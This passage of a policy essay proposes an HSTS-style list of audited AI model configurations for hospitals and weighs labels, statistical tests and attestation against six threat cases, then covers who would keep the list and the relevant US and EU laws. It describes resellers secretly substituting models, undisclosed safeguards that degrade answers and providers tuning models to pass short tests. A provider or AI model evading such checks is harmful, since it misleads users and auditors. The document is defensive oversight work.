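Stopping at step 3 makes sense for a hospital that has decided to use only tested models. In a general chat app, it would block every new or obscure model. The app could instead let people use an unlisted model and tell them that nobody has tested it for the list.

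### Six situations

The table shows what the hospital's program would do with three kinds of evidence. The attestation column assumes that the measurement covers the full configuration.

| Situation | Provider's label | Statistical tests | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network attacker blocks the service to force a switch | Stops, because no other service is listed | Stops, for the same reason | Stops, for the same reason |
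| A dishonest reseller serves a cheaper model | Accepts it | Accepts it at first, and may flag it after hundreds of requests | Refuses before sending the question |
| A retired name leads to a newer model | Refuses if the reply gives the new name | Accepts it at first, and probably notices the change later | Refuses until the new model has an entry |
| A disclosed safety router uses version 1 | Accepts it | Accepts it, perhaps after a false alarm | Accepts it after checking version 1's entry |
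| An undisclosed safeguard weakens answers on one topic | Accepts it | Misses it unless the tests include that topic | Refuses if the provider added it after the audit |
| Researchers find a flaw in version 2 | Accepts version 2 until a new list arrives or the entry expires | Same | Same |

The **network attacker** fails no matter what evidence the client has, because the client decides where to send the question. The attacker can still keep the hospital from getting an answer.

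Attestation is a very strong protection against a **dishonest reseller**, whereas labels are useless. The reseller could pass the client's encrypted messages to a genuine machine and charge for it, but then the hospital would get the right model. Honest resellers without the right hardware would also fail the attestation check.

Unlike an HSTS rule, the list's entry for a retired name couldn't be cancelled by the provider, because the entry would belong to someone else. If `grok-4-0709` had been on such a list, a client using attestation would have refused Grok 4.3 on 15 May, unless the list's keeper had read xAI's notice and tested the newer model in time.

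The **disclosed router** shows why an entry needs a fallback field. The field's condition stops the platform from using version 1 just because version 2 is busy. With labels alone, this works only if the platform honestly reports why it used version 1.

The **undisclosed safeguard** is the hardest of the six. If a provider adds something like Fable 5's original restriction a month after the audit, the configuration digest changes and the client stops. But if the safeguard was there from the start, the auditor tested a configuration that included it, so the digest matches and attestation confirms that the service is running exactly what the auditor approved. Only an auditor who could read the configuration, or who happened to test the restricted topic, would find the safeguard.

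When researchers find a flaw in version 2, better evidence about the model doesn't help, because the right model is running. The entry's expiry date limits the harm if the platform blocks the new list.

Labels alone work well in the cases of the network attacker and the disclosed router, and sometimes in that of the retired name. A keeper could therefore start with providers that label their answers honestly, and add measurements as attestation becomes available. But people might read more into "listed" than the evidence supports, as many do with a website's padlock.

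### Who would keep it

Providers know immediately when their configurations change, so whoever keeps the list would need their help. But a provider that kept the list could delete an inconvenient entry or choose an easy test, which would bring back the main weakness of HSTS in this setting.

**Makers of independent apps** are in roughly the same position as browser makers. They control the client, and wrong refusals would drive users away. But they have less reason to pay for safety tests, and the most popular apps belong to the providers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

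**Cloud platforms and gateways** could introduce a list quickly, since some already let customers choose which companies and precisions to accept. But they profit from deciding where requests go, and the list is partly meant to expose dishonest platforms and gateways.

**Auditors** have the necessary skills, but the developer they are testing often pays them. An earlier version of Illinois's AI audit law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, addresses this by barring any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the result. It also requires the lead auditor to sign the report.

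An auditor who works without the developer's consent may also breach the developer's terms. Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, explicitly prohibits it. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

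Governments could require developers to cooperate and allow testing. But if an official list decided which models hospitals could use, it would amount to a licensing system, with appeals and political pressure. That system would probably also approve urgent fixes too slowly.

The best keeper of the list is probably a group of customers with similar needs, such as hospitals, who hire the auditors and publish the list jointly. They suffer if a listed model leaks records or a mistaken refusal leaves them without a model, so they have reason to avoid both errors. A large group could also demand configuration digests in its contracts. People who use a chatbot at home have no such group, and the provider would still own their app.

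### Frequent releases, small developers and wrong entries

A model list would need far more work than the web's list, which relies on automatic tests. Suppose nine developers each have five listed models on three platforms, and each configuration changes twice a week. That makes 270 approvals a week. If each approval took an auditor two hours, the list would need about 14 full-time auditors.

Computing costs would be a smaller problem, at least for small models. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues paid, a test that used two million tokens would cost between $2.40 and $116, depending on the hardware.

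The keeper could reduce the work by matching the test to the change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three levels for what providers must disclose. A large shift in abilities or refusals would lead to a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would lead to updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a classifier would lead to a logged notice. The keeper could similarly run a short automatic test when a classifier changes, and a full audit only if the results moved. Providers might then tune their models to the short test, so the keeper would have to vary the questions.

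Joining the list would be harder for small developers than it is for small website owners. A website owner submits a form for free, but a model developer would need an audit and, for the strongest check, protected hardware. If hospitals' insurers began to require listed models, a small company could lose its customers even if its model was safe. Publishing the weights would help, because any auditor could then test the model and any suitable hosting company could serve it. The list's keeper could also pay for some audits, though someone would have to choose which.

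If the auditor overlooks a flaw in a listed model, patients' records may leak. If someone enters the wrong digest, every client refuses a good model at once, much as Smashing Magazine's mistaken pins locked out its readers. The list keeper's contract should make it liable for both leaks and outages, because a keeper liable only for leaks would remove entries at the slightest doubt, and one liable only for outages would leave doubtful models on the list. An auditor could more easily accept liability for a narrow statement, such as "38 of 2,000 attempts succeeded", than for a promise that a model is safe for hospitals.

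### What the law already supplies

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide some of the material for a list. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, it must also publish a report with the release date, the intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. The law doesn't require a digest, and each developer's framework sets its own criteria for when a modification is substantial.

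These reports wouldn't cover the hospital's main concern. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A model that reveals patient records would normally fall far short of these thresholds. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes small open models.

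New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires much the same reports. A state office must also publish a list of registered large developers, but not of their models. Only the state can enforce the act, so users can't sue under it. Companies that only host other developers' models or build on them aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so most resellers and gateways don't have these duties.

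From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Penalties reach $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the act and has adequate internal controls, rather than which model answers customers on a given day. An annual audit would also be far too infrequent for entries that expire after a week. The earlier text of the bill required machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would help whoever maintains a preload list.

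Under the EU's AI Act, a changed model often counts as the same model, even though its digest would differ. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. Under them, a model remains legally the same if its original provider develops it further, even by fine-tuning it after release. Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A reseller that reduced a model's precision would fall far below that threshold. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes.

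US rules on deceptive claims reach further in one respect, because they also cover resellers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Selling access to GPT-5 and secretly serving a small open model would be a clear example. California and New York also ban frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Such rules are enforced after the fact and require evidence, and many of the shadow APIs' operators didn't clearly identify themselves. A signed, dated entry would at least prove what a company had agreed to serve, though it might also make a cautious company less willing to agree.

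None of these laws expressly requires a company to notify users whenever a different model starts answering them. A company that promised a particular model might have to disclose a switch to avoid deceiving customers, but that depends on the promise. If a company redirects an old model name to a model that already has a published report, the California and New York laws don't appear to require anything new.

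New York could change this without passing another law. The act lets the state office consider additional publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. For example, the office could ask large developers to publish a dated notice and a new configuration digest whenever they change what a model name points to. That would give whoever maintains a list the information they most need, although it wouldn't cover resellers.
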